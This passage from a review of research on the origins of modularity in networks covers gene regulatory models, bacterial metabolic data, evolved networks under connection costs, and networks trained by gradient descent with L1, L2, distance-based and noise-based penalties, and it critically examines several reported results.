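Very fast switching in the linear model amounts to averaging the two fitness functions, which is the same as requiring both sets of outputs at once. A single fixed goal containing all the pairs would therefore produce the same modular matrix. Logic circuits are different, because no circuit can compute "and" and "or" with the same output. Still, the linear case raises the question of whether goals have to change over time, or whether it's enough for a network to have many tasks.

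*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) studies this in a model of gene regulation. Each network has ten genes, each active or inactive, and a gene's next state depends on which other genes are activating or repressing it. The network's state changes step by step until it settles into a stable pattern. In an animal, different patterns could correspond to different cell types, all produced by the same genes from different starting conditions.

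For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled reliably into one pattern, even from slightly disturbed starting states. For the next 1,500 generations, it favoured networks that could produce both this pattern and a second one, in which five genes kept the same state and the other five had the opposite state. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example, the best network's normalised *Q* rose from −0.1 to 0.7, and its modules separated the five constant genes from the five that switched. The increase persisted for at least 10,000 more generations, although the selection criteria stayed the same.

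The reason seems to be that selection removes connections through which genes that have to switch and genes that have to stay constant interfere with each other. A switching gene can disturb a constant one, and a constant gene can keep another from switching. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner tested this explanation with a second pattern in which all ten genes had the opposite state. The networks evolved to produce both patterns but didn't become more modular, as expected if all the genes switch together and none has to stay constant. A third pattern that split the genes into smaller groups raised modularity further.

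The mutation rule favoured sparse networks, with about two or three regulators per gene, and sparse networks are easier to divide into modules. But modularity didn't rise when networks evolved under the same rule towards only one pattern, or without selection, so sparseness may have helped but can't have been the whole cause.

The modules also made some later changes easier. After networks had evolved three patterns, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner selected for a fourth. Fitness rose much faster when the fourth pattern combined one module's states from one old pattern with the other module's states from another than when it was random. Circuits evolved under varying goals have the same kind of advantage, but this population had only been given additional patterns to produce and had never faced a changing goal of that sort.

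In the switching experiments, a lineage has to mutate every time the goal changes, whereas in the gene networks one genome must handle every condition. The second case seems closer to how most neural networks are trained, since a single set of weights has to handle all the examples. But a varied dataset places modular demands on a network only if some of the network's parts have to change while others stay the same.

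### Do natural environments change in this way?

Kashtan gives eating, moving and mating as examples of functions that different environments require in different combinations. More concretely, a bacterium can import the amino acid histidine and stop making its own if its surroundings contain any, but otherwise has to make it. The supply of other nutrients also varies, so the bacterium faces many combinations of the same small tasks.

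Espinosa-Soto and Wagner accept that environments often change, but doubt that they often change modularly. They point to the gene network that divides the bodies of flies and other insects into segments, a robust module that does a similar job in many species. The module persists even though it seems unlikely that the demands on a fly's segments have kept fluctuating until today. Varying goals therefore probably can't explain it, but producing several patterns at once could.

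Goals also have to change often enough to maintain the modules. In the circuits, modules disappeared within tens of generations under a fixed goal when the scoring favoured small circuits. In the linear model, they last for a time of about 1/*ε*, so modules survive longer without change if they reduce fitness less. Judging whether nature changes often enough therefore requires knowing how much a given module reduces the organism's fitness.

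Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, looked for the effect in 117 species of bacteria. They sorted the species into six groups by how variable their habitats were, from bacteria that can live only with a host to bacteria in soil. For each species they built a metabolic network whose nodes were substances, connected when a reaction turns one into another. Normalised *Q* had a correlation of 0.63 with habitat variability, but bacteria in variable habitats also have larger networks. After removing the effect of size, the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the remaining variation.

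Parter and colleagues also describe how a module may have disappeared. *E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, has separate pathways for making histidine and purines, and both produce a substance called AICAR. The related bacterium *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it must always make histidine. Its purine pathway can use the AICAR from histidine production, and the two pathways have partly merged. Such merging is expected after a varying goal becomes fixed, but this is only one pair of species.

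The broader correlation disappeared when it was tested with newer data. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) repeated the analysis on 115 of the species and found a correlation of −0.03 with a newer version of the same reaction database. The same procedure gave 0.31 with an older version. For bacteria in variable habitats, the database updates tended to add reactions between substances already in the network, which can blur the boundaries of modules. For bacteria in the most constant habitats, the updates more often added new substances and whole new pathways. The original pattern may therefore reflect gaps in what biochemists knew at the time.

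Takemoto doesn't rule out an effect of habitat and argues that the six groups may be a poor measure of variability. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that bacteria with modular metabolisms might adapt more easily and so spread to more varied habitats, which means even a solid correlation wouldn't show which caused which. The bacterial data therefore offer little support for the idea that varying goals produce modularity, although *Buchnera* shows how modularity could be lost.

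### Attempts to repeat the effect

The researchers who proposed the intervention-based measure of information described earlier tried to reproduce the retina result and failed. Their networks were non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference. They also used evolution, so their experiment didn't test gradient descent. They chose parents in a simpler way than Kashtan and Alon did, so the repetition wasn't exact, and they hadn't tried the logic circuits. But if varying goals are a general cause of modularity in nature, the effect shouldn't depend on such details.

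The group suggested that their networks might have become finely tuned to the one repeated switch between goals. The argument about mutations above does not account for this possibility, which would explain why a non-modular network could survive. Another possibility is that their search couldn't find the modular solutions. To distinguish between these explanations, they proposed drawing goals from a large set with the same subtasks and never repeating a goal.

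A reader of their posts tried something close to this with gradient descent. The network took an image of two handwritten digits side by side, *x* and *y*, and was trained to output *ax* + *by*. The multipliers *a* and *b* were random nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8 and changed after every ten passes through the data. For the last ten passes both were 1, to allow comparison with networks trained on *x* + *y* from the start. The reader then replaced one of the two digits and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to its size. If each digit had its own part of the network, much of the activity should stay the same.

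The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and about 0.55 with varying goals, a reduction of about a fifth, over roughly four runs of each. The difference is in the expected direction, but the measure would also fall if a network responded less to any change in its input, and one or two of the runs with varying goals failed to learn anything.

*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) tested gradient descent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten categories. The network's goal alternated between recognising aeroplanes and recognising trucks, switching after each pass through the data. At each switch, the method also multiplied the weights of the network's image filters by 0.99. The final *Q* was 0.204, compared with 0.187 for a network trained only to recognise aeroplanes. Shrinking the weights without switching the goal gave 0.200, about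 three-quarters of the increase. These figures come from single networks, so the remaining difference of 0.004 could easily be chance.

Other results in the same paper are more favourable to varying goals. Modularity tended to rise as the number of alternating categories grew from two to eight, and the network that had alternated between aeroplanes and trucks learned to recognise cats faster than the one trained only on aeroplanes. But unlike the circuit goals, "aeroplane" and "truck" are not two combinations of the same subgoals. They share features such as edges and curves, and nobody knows in advance which modules a network should form for them. Finding the modules during training and shrinking only the connections between them worked much better, which is less surprising because this acts directly on what *Q* measures. It raised *Q* to 0.55, compared with 0.23 for ordinary training at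 the same learning rate.

In one case the effect under gradient descent is certain. The hill-climbing in the linear model is gradient descent on the squared error plus a penalty on squared weights, so the proof applies to a single layer trained in this way. It doesn't extend even to two linear layers. Consider again a network that copies two inputs through two middle units, this time with every weight equal to 0.71 or −0.71, where 0.71 stands for 1/√2:

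- *m*₁ = 0.71(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *m*₂ = 0.71(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y*₁ = 0.71(*m*₁ + *m*₂) = *x*₁
- *y*₂ = 0.71(*m*₁ − *m*₂) = *x*₂

This network is fully connected, but it copies every input correctly, so it satisfies both of the alternating goals and any other goal that two separate wires would satisfy. The penalty is also the same for both designs, because the fully connected network has eight weights whose squares are ½ and the wires have four weights of 1, so both sums are 4. Nonlinear units can break this tie, but nothing in the proof suggests that they will favour modules. A penalty on the number of connections would again favour the wires.

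## Connection costs in evolved networks

Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Neuroscientists from Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 onwards have suggested that selection to reduce these burdens might make brains modular as a side effect. Clune and colleagues tested this by evolving networks under selection against connections while the goal stayed the same. If the idea is right, modularity doesn't depend on a changing environment, because wiring uses material and energy in every generation.

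### The retina experiment

The networks evolved to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel retina contained an object, the task described earlier. Each network had eight inputs, three middle layers with at most eight, four and two units, and one output. Weights could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and biases were whole numbers from −2 to 2. Performance was the share of the 256 possible images that a network classified correctly. Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials with a connection cost and 50 without, each with 1,000 networks and 25,000 generations.

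The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs sat in a row, one step apart, and the middle units were placed to minimise this total. If we ignore outgoing connections, a middle unit that joins two neighbouring pixels sits halfway between them, and the cost of its connections is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. For a unit that joins the two outermost pixels, seven steps apart, the cost is 2 × 3.5² = 24.5.

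The algorithm gave performance more weight than connection cost, which it considered in only 25% of comparisons between networks. In those comparisons, one network beat another only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on one. A network with a low connection cost and a few errors could therefore survive alongside one with a high connection cost and no errors. The results were similar when the algorithm considered connection cost in every comparison.

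| | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Units that solve the left and right halves perfectly | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Median generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

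For the second row, Clune and colleagues split each final network into two groups, choosing the split with the highest *Q*, and checked which inputs fell into which group. The networks evolved with a connection cost also performed better, with a median score of 1.0 compared with 0.98 without the cost, even though they had an extra demand to meet. They had fewer units and connections, so evolution had fewer parameters to tune. When Clune and colleagues replaced the cost with a random number, both modularity and performance were significantly lower than with a real cost, so adding just any second objective doesn't produce the same benefit.

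### Why the cheapest networks are modular

Clune and colleagues mapped where high-performing networks occur, with connection cost on one axis and modularity on the other. They couldn't find these networks by random sampling, since none of more than two billion random networks performed well. They instead ran a search that rewarded networks both for performing well and for having a combination of cost and modularity far from those already on the map. Each point on the map shows the best network found there across 30 searches.

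Perfect networks appear throughout the map of connection cost and modularity. Below a cost of about 125, however, they tend to be more modular as the cost falls, and those with the lowest costs are all modular. Populations evolved without a penalty for connection cost mostly stayed among high-cost, non-modular networks, while the penalty pushed populations towards low-cost, modular ones.

Counting connections shows why this corner exists. Fully connected, the network has 8 × 8 + 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 106 connections. Splitting it into left and right halves that meet only at the output, each with four inputs and layers of four, two and one units, leaves at most 54. The output needs one bit from each half, so the other 52 connections aren't necessary. Removing them would hurt performance on a task where each half needed details from the other.

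### Adapting to a new goal

For the adaptation test, Clune and colleagues collected 50 perfect networks from each condition, which took 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without. They filled a population with 1,000 copies of one network, changed the goal, and counted the generations until a perfect network appeared. They repeated this 50 times for each network. The connection cost still applied to the networks that had evolved with it.

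Three generations is very fast, but a small example makes it plausible. Suppose one unit outputs 1 if there is an object on the left and −1 otherwise, and another unit does the same for the right. The output unit adds these two numbers and its bias, and outputs yes if the total is at least 0. With a bias of −1 it outputs yes only if both objects are present, and with a bias of 0 it outputs yes if either is, so one mutation is enough to switch from "both" to "either". A unit's bias had about a 2% chance per generation of going up by one, so around 20 of the 1,000 copies would get this mutation in the first generation. The opposite change can take two mutations, because the bias may start at 1, which also gives "either", and lowering it to 0 doesn't change any answers. This may partly explain why that direction took longer.

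With a fixed goal, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as modularly varying goals did at their best, and the two together produced more than either alone. When the goals changed too slowly to have much effect, networks with a cost were significantly more modular than networks without one.

It is less clear that modularity caused the fast adaptation. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) tested whether a connection cost would produce hierarchy, meaning modules made of smaller modules. They ran a similar experiment on a task with several levels. The network receives eight bits, and one way to find the answer is to combine neighbouring pairs with AND, combine the four results in pairs with XOR, and combine the last two with AND.

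They measured hierarchy by how unequally influence is spread over a network. The influence of unit *i* is

*C*(*i*) = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ 1/*d*(*i*, *j*), summed over all units *j* that *i* can reach

where *N* is the number of units and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of steps from *i* to *j*. The hierarchy score is

*H* = Σ (*C*_max − *C*(*i*)) / (*N* − 1), summed over all units *i*

where *C*_max is the highest influence of any unit. In a ring whose connections all run the same way round, every unit has equal influence and *H* is 0. If one unit sends a connection to every other unit and there are no other connections, *H* is 1. The second network has no modules, so a high *H* doesn't by itself show that there are modules inside modules.

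Mengistu and colleagues also checked which subproblems the networks solved. They counted a subproblem as solved if some threshold on the output of a unit, or on the summed outputs of several units in a layer, always separated the yes answers from the no answers. Across 30 trials per condition, networks with a connection cost solved significantly more subproblems than networks without one, had higher *Q* and *H*, and found solutions sooner.

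In a further condition, selection favoured networks that performed well and had low connection costs and a *low* modularity score. These networks were no more modular than networks evolved for performance alone, but they solved more subproblems, scored higher on hierarchy and adapted faster to a new goal. Mengistu and colleagues attribute the faster adaptation to hierarchy, but acknowledge that sparsity might explain some or all of it, since a sparse network has fewer weights to adjust. The same doubt applies to the difference between 3 and 65 generations. The bias example suggests another possible explanation, because the single mutation there works when each subproblem has its own unit, and this can be true even if the wiring around those units has a low *Q*.

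### How much of the effect is sparsity?

Mengistu and colleagues also generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, from 11 to 58, requiring only that every input had a path to the output. The networks with fewer connections were more modular, although they had not been selected for any task. A connection cost could therefore raise the modularity score *Q* just by removing connections, regardless of which ones.

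Espinosa-Soto (2018), *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, shows how large this effect can be. Random networks of ten genes had an average best *Q* of 0.135 with 50 connections and 0.278 with 20. The difference disappeared when each network's *Q* was normalised as the number of standard deviations from the mean for random networks with the same degrees, which is a different scale from Qm. The medians of 0.18 and 0.42 in the retina experiment are raw scores, and the networks with a connection cost had fewer connections, so sparsity alone almost certainly explains part of the gap.

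As a control, Clune and colleagues had networks report whether any four pixels were on, a task that can't be split into left and right subproblems. The connection cost still raised *Q*, but *Q* was lower than on the retina task, which suggests that the structure of the task also contributes.

Geometry could also explain part of the modularity, but two variations of the experiment make it less likely to be the main cause. The pixels on each half of the retina are next to each other, so a penalty on connection length might separate left from right whatever the network computes. However, penalizing the number of connections instead of their length still made networks more modular. So did putting the inputs in random positions, which gave a median *Q* of 0.35, not significantly different from the original result.

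The location of the boundaries between modules is stronger evidence that the task has an effect. Eight inputs can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, only one of which separates left from right. A random even split would therefore separate them about 3% of the time, compared with the 56% observed. This comparison overstates the evidence, because the cost on length makes groups of neighbouring inputs more likely. But that doesn't explain why 39% of the trials with a cost produced units that solve the two subproblems perfectly, when no trial without one did. Removing connections raises *Q* on any task, but the task seems to influence which connections a network can do without.

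Espinosa-Soto tested the effect of sparsity without a connection cost. The gene networks were like those in the previous section, and selection again favored first one pattern of gene activity, then two. The mutation rule set the approximate number of connections. Espinosa-Soto measured modularity for the division into constant and switching genes, so a search for the best division couldn't inflate the score.

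| Connections, out of 100 possible | Score after selection for one pattern | Score after selection for two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | −0.14 | 2.57 |
| About 70 | 0.07 | 1.29 |

The scores are in standard deviations above random networks. The dense networks became more modular than chance without losing connections, but the increase was about twice as large in the sparse ones. Sparse populations also adapted more often. With about 20 connections, 485 of 500 populations succeeded, while with about 70 only 293 did. Sparsity was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity in this model, but it strengthened the effect of selection for two patterns.

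Real gene networks are also more modular than their sparsity would predict. Espinosa-Soto examined twelve that guide development in plants and animals, and each was more modular than the average random network with the same degrees. If each network were equally likely to fall above or below that average, all twelve would fall above it once in 4,096 times. The difference ranged from 0.4 standard deviations in a network for maturing immune cells to 11 in one for sea urchin embryos.

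### What a penalty counts

These results seem to conflict with those from Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits, where a slight preference for smaller circuits destroyed modularity. Kashtan and Alon penalised gates, while Clune and colleagues penalised connections, but this difference can't fully explain the conflict. A NAND gate always has two inputs, so penalising the connections into gates would be the same as penalising gates.

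The table compares several penalties on examples from earlier sections. The small network is the one that turns the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). Its connection lengths assume that its four units are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1.

| Penalty | Example | Modular | Tangled | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | Small network | 2 | 1 | Tangled |
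| Number of connections | Small network | 2 | 4 | Modular |
| Sum of squared lengths | Small network | 2 | 6 | Modular |
| Number of gates | Typical logic circuits | 11 | 10 | Tangled |
| Connections into gates | Typical logic circuits | 22 | 20 | Tangled |

In the retina networks, a unit can have one to eight incoming connections, so evolution can remove the connections between the two halves and keep all the units. But a circuit can reduce its connections only by losing a whole gate. One way to do this is to have another gate serve both halves, which connects them.

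The modular circuit's eleventh gate makes it easy to switch goals. When the goal is "and", the first two gates of the circuit's final part have the same inputs, so one of them is redundant. If the goal never changes again, the circuit can drop this gate and still be modular, with 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 gates. The typical tangled circuit also has 10 gates, so the penalty no longer favors either design. Mutations can then move the population to tangled circuits of the same size, which are probably far more numerous. The gate counts don't prove that this happened, but they show how a preference for small circuits could remove the benefit of modularity without penalizing modules themselves.

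Small size doesn't always reduce modularity either. The retina networks evolved with a connection cost were modular, though they had fewer units as well as fewer connections. Whether a penalty produces modularity depends on whether the working design with the lowest penalty is modular. The same question applies to the sparsity penalties that people use with gradient descent, some of which act on squared weights and others on absolute values.

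### Mutations that make connections fade

Networks can also become sparse when their score includes no penalty for connections. As described earlier, Friedlander and colleagues found that mutations that multiply a weight by a random number lead to modular networks, while mutations that add a random number don't. They argue that multiplication is more realistic for genes. A mutation typically adds to or subtracts from the binding energy between two molecules, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so each mutation multiplies the strength.

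The simplest example has two weights, *x* and *y*, and the goal is *x* + *y* = 1, so the perfect solutions form a line. When mutations add random numbers to the weights, the population spreads out along this line. When mutations multiply the weights by random numbers, the population gathers near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one weight is almost zero. A 10% mutation changes a weight of 0.5 by 0.05 but a weight of 0.01 by only 0.001, so a weight that has become small tends to stay small. Some multiplying rules also favour shrinking. If ×0.5 and ×1.5 are equally likely, one of each leaves a weight at 0.75 of its original size. But a rule with equal chances of increasing and decreasing a weight also produced sparse solutions, so the effect doesn't depend on this bias.

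In the two-layer model, a network can be sparse without being modular. The model has *D* inputs, *D* middle units and *D* outputs. When the goal is an invertible matrix with no zeros, every output depends on every input. Friedlander and colleagues proved that at most *D*² − *D* of the 2*D*² weights can then be zero, or 6 of 18 when *D* = 3. Simulations in which mutations multiplied the weights reached this maximum, and the resulting networks were sparse but not divided into separate modules. If each output only has to copy its own input, 12 of the 18 weights can be zero, and the remaining six form three separate paths from input to output. The mutation rule is the same in both cases, so the goal accounts for the modules.

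Deleting connections outright doesn't work as well. Clune and colleagues made deletions up to ten times as likely as additions, without a connection cost, and the networks had no fewer connections and were no more modular. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh tried larger networks, with 96 inputs and 48 middle units. When the wiring was fixed in advance at this size, modular networks slightly outperformed non-modular ones. But when the wiring could evolve gradually, the networks always ended up non-modular, even if a lost connection could never come back. Letting evolution duplicate a small working network to make several modules looked more promising.

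Co-adaptation may explain why fading and deletion have different effects. When weights are closely fitted to one another, deleting a single connection can make the output worse, as in the copying network at the start. This can keep a network non-modular even when a better modular network exists, as in Tosh's simulations. A connection that shrinks in small steps gives the other weights time to adjust. The intermediate networks can still be slightly worse than their parents, which would explain why Friedlander and colleagues got modules only when selection wasn't too strict. A connection cost can also help, because a network that loses a connection and makes a few more errors can survive selection by having fewer connections.

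### Evolved reservoirs

Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, reports that connection costs fell in reservoirs selected only for low prediction error. A reservoir is a network whose random internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights from its units to the output. Each generation had 300 reservoirs, which had to predict a chaotic pattern that changes over space and time. A cost measure combining total connection strength, density and path length fell from about 68 to about 29. Dehghani also reports that modularity settled at an intermediate level of 0.44, and interprets this as a balance between separating functions and integrating them.

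But 0.44 is a rescaled score, because Dehghani set the lowest *Q* in the population to 0 and the highest to 1. The raw scores ranged from −0.028 to 0.036, so a *Q* of zero becomes 0.028/0.064 ≈ 0.44. The supposed intermediate level therefore represents no modularity. The average raw *Q* also stayed within about 0.002 of zero from the first generation onwards, so it is hard to argue that selection brought it there.

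These reservoirs could hardly have evolved modules. Evolution acted on five settings, including network size and the average number of connections per unit, and the program drew new random connections for every reservoir. Selection could reduce the average amount of wiring, but it couldn't preserve which units were connected to which.

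## Sparsity, distance and noise in networks trained by gradient descent

Clune and colleagues could penalise the number of connections because evolution only requires comparing scores. Gradient descent needs a slope, and the number of connections doesn't provide one, because it stays the same while a weight shrinks and drops by one only when the weight reaches zero. Penalties in trained networks therefore usually apply to the sizes of the weights. Researchers have also added noise to units or made groups of units compete for inputs.

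### Short connections and the choice of error measure

In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992), Jacobs and Jordan gave learning networks a bias toward short connections and found that the networks tended to decompose their tasks. Other work from the period suggested that modules help learning even without such a bias. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn had trained networks to report which of nine patterns appeared in an image and in which of nine positions, and networks with separate units for "what" and "where" learned more easily.

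This second result depended on the learning rule. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria used gradient descent to train the weights and evolution, with learning speed as fitness, to select which middle units served which task. The evolved networks had separate middle units for each task when training minimised the squared error, but not when it minimised cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification. With cross-entropy, every middle unit served both tasks, and these networks learned faster than the modular ones.

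Networks correct mistakes at different speeds under squared error and cross-entropy. If an output is *o* and should be *t*, the weight changes are proportional to (*t* − *o*) *o*(1 − *o*) under squared error and to *t* − *o* under cross-entropy. For an output of 0.99 that should be 0, these are about −0.01 and −0.99. Learning one task can push the other task's outputs to the wrong extreme, and the network then corrects them about a hundred times more slowly under squared error. Giving each task separate units avoids this interference, as does using cross-entropy.

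The doubt didn't apply to limits on connections. Bullinaria repeated the simulations with only a fraction of the connections allowed, and let evolution choose the error measure as well. With 72 middle units, the number of shared units fell almost linearly as the fraction dropped, and was close to zero from one half downwards. Full modularity also requires a fraction of one half, because a unit that serves one task connects to nine of the eighteen outputs. In a separate simulation of growing brains, Bowers and Bullinaria found modules only after they limited the length of connections and placed the two tasks' outputs far enough apart, which agrees with Jacobs and Jordan's result.

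### Giving units a position

Ordinary training doesn't depend on where a unit sits in its layer. If two units swap places and keep their connections, neither the error nor the usual penalties change. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, removed this symmetry with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They arranged the units in a plane, with one row per layer, and added a penalty to the error:

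*λ* Σ *d* |*w*|, summed over all connections

- *w* is the weight of the connection.
- *d* is its length, which is the gap between the rows plus the sideways distance.
- *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

A similar term covers the biases. Without the sideways distance, the weight penalty would be the standard L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Gradient descent can weaken a long connection but can't move a unit. Suppose two units in the same row are 2 apart, the rows are 0.1 apart, and each unit has a connection of weight 1 to the input directly above the other. Each connection has a penalty of 2.1. Swapping the units reduces this to 0.1 without changing what the network computes, whereas gradient descent would have to dismantle each unit's function and rebuild it in the other place. The method therefore pauses at regular intervals, such as every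 200 training steps, takes the most strongly connected units in each layer, and for each one makes the swap that lowers its penalty the most. Inputs and outputs can also move, so no one needs to know beforehand which inputs belong together.

One test had four inputs and two outputs, *y*₁ = *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and *y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³. The trained network split into two parallel modules, one for each output. In another test the output was the square root of (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)², and one layer kept a single active unit that closely followed the sum under the root. Liu and colleagues also compared penalties on a regression problem, where L1 alone made the network fairly sparse but not modular.

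The method made these networks less accurate. On three sets of formulas, the error was small to begin with but rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

Modules with separate wiring didn't always have separate functions. In one task, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and it formed three parallel modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to majority voting, but removing one of three voters usually doesn't change the result of a vote. These modules had become co-adapted, although few connections joined them.

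*Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* applied the method to networks whose units feed back into each other. Units with related functions ended up close together, and the networks balanced performance against sparsity better than networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) combined the method with an automated search for the parts of a network that carry out a task. The original experiments took at most two hours on one ordinary processor, so they don't show whether the method would work for large language models.

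### Why L1 removes connections and L2 only shrinks them

The main alternative to L1 is L2, which penalises squared weights. To compare them, consider a single weight *w* with error ½(*w* − *g*)², which is smallest at *w* = *g*, and add a penalty of either 0.1 × |*w*| or 0.1 × *w*².

| Value the data favour | Result with L1 | Result with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

L1 pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, here 0.1, however small the weight is. A connection disappears if strengthening it reduces the error at a lower rate than this. L2 pulls with a force of 0.2 × *w*, which fades as the weight shrinks, so even a slightly useful connection keeps a small weight.

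L1 also favours modules in the network that copies two inputs through two middle units, where L2 favours neither version. The absolute weights add up to 4 for the wires and 8 × 0.71 ≈ 5.7 for the fully connected version. But L1 doesn't favour the modular version of the one-layer network that turns (1, 1) into (1, 1), because weights of 1 and 0 have the same absolute sum as weights of ½ and ½.

### Five tasks in one network

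Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested these penalties on a network learning five tasks at once. The network received two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and had to output the last seven bits of *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). All five tasks shared three middle layers of 300 units, and each task had its own outputs.

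After training, Shi and colleagues estimated how much each task's outputs would change if a given weight were zero, and selected the quarter of weights in each layer that mattered most for each task. If *p*ᵣ is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on task *r*, the weight's specialisation is

(Σ *p*ᵣ² − ⅕) / (1 − ⅕), summed over the five tasks

This value is 1 if the weight affects only one task, 0.375 if it affects two equally, and 0 if it affects all five equally. The modularity score *M* is the average of this value over the selected weights, with influential weights counting for more. It measures functional modularity and, unlike *Q*, doesn't depend on which units connect to which.

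The median *M* for the weights leading into the last middle layer was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak L1 penalty, 0.883 with a penalty five times as strong, and 0.874 with one ten times as strong. Each median comes from 30 networks. The weights leading into the first middle layer stayed only weakly specialised, probably because the tasks can share early processing of the same two numbers. The separate outputs may also help the last middle layer specialise, because when a unit there loses its connections to four tasks' outputs, every weight leading into it matters only for the fifth task.

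L2 gave clearly lower scores than L1 in the deeper layers, and more weights were selected for each task, but they performed it less well. Part of this difference may come from the penalty's strength rather than its form, because Shi and colleagues multiplied both penalties by the same number, which makes L2 pull less than L1 on any weight smaller than ½. But a penalty on the square root of the absolute weights, which also drives weights to zero, had much the same effect as L1. This supports the explanation that removing connections matters more than shrinking them.

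To check that the selected weights were responsible for a given task, Shi and colleagues kept those weights and set the rest to zero. The network still performed that task well but did worse on the others. They found the same pattern with simple logical operations, with arithmetic on pictures of digits, and in a small transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Performance on the other tasks fell by varying amounts because related calculations share some weights.

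They then computed *a*(*a* + *b*) by combining parts for simpler tasks, without retraining. One version ran the addition part on *a* and *b*, rounded its outputs to bits, and passed them with *a* to the multiplication part. The other calculated *a*² and *ab* separately and sent both to the addition part. With the two stronger penalties, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's bit-by-bit accuracy on *a*(*a* + *b*).

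The parts could also be recombined in networks trained without a penalty, though those parts were much larger. Even the complete network could in principle be used twice in this way, because it takes two numbers and outputs their sum and product. The experiment therefore shows that a small set of weights is enough for each step, but not that modularity made the reuse possible.

In a shorter training run, sharing one network among five tasks also lowered average accuracy, from 86.8% for five separate networks to 76.4%. All the networks had an L1 penalty, so this comparison doesn't show how much the penalty itself lowers accuracy.

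### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons fire noisily, and the noise tends to grow with the firing rate. In a Poisson process, for example, the variance equals the mean. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete tested whether such noise makes networks modular. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different curved function of one input. During training, they added random noise to every middle unit, with a variance proportional to |*h*|^*α*, where *h* is the unit's activity.

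With *α* = 0, the noise was equally strong for all units, and the network did not form modules. With *α* = 1, as in a Poisson process, or *α* = 2, the middle units split into four groups, one for each input. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but also increased the error.

Noise can harm a tangled network because its outputs rely on unwanted signals cancelling. In the fully connected copying network with weights of ±0.71, the inputs 1 and 10 give the middle units activities of about 7.8 and −6.4, which combine to give a first output of 1. If each activity varies by 10%, the first output varies by about 0.7. With separate wires, it would vary by only 0.1.

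But the second output improves, from a variation of 1 with separate wires to 0.7 in the tangled network. The total squared error is 1.01 in both, so separating the signals does not make this linear network less sensitive to noise overall. Consistent with this, when Qian and colleagues trained a network without nonlinear units to copy its inputs, it stayed tangled even with *α* = 2. In practice, networks with nonlinear units do separate their signals, although the study has only an approximate argument for why. Units whose output levels off for large inputs, such as tanh units, gave weaker modules than variants of ReLU.

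Noise slows training, so Qian and colleagues derived a penalty that has a similar effect without randomness:

Σ *w*² *h*², summed over all connections

Here *w* is the connection's weight and *h* is the activity of the unit that sends the signal. With *α* = 0, the same derivation gives a plain L2 penalty, which didn't produce modules. Penalising activity alone produced modules but left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because a unit with weak outgoing connections adds almost nothing to the penalty when it is active. Dropout also produced modular wiring in this task, since its noise grows with activity as well.

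The penalty separates signals only where the task allows it. When the task required mixing two inputs before the curved functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When the task required mixing the outputs of two functions, the network kept the channels separate until the last layer.

L1 didn't produce modules in this study, which seems to conflict with the results of Shi and colleagues. In one test, a linear network copied four inputs through 32 middle units. L1 gave sparse wiring that the study classes as non-modular, while the noise penalty gave each input a whole group of active units. The smallest possible sum of absolute weights for this task is 8, and only four separate paths, each through its own middle unit, achieve it, leaving 28 units unused. If training with L1 got close to this solution, the disagreement with Shi and colleagues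 is mostly about whether a single path counts as a module.

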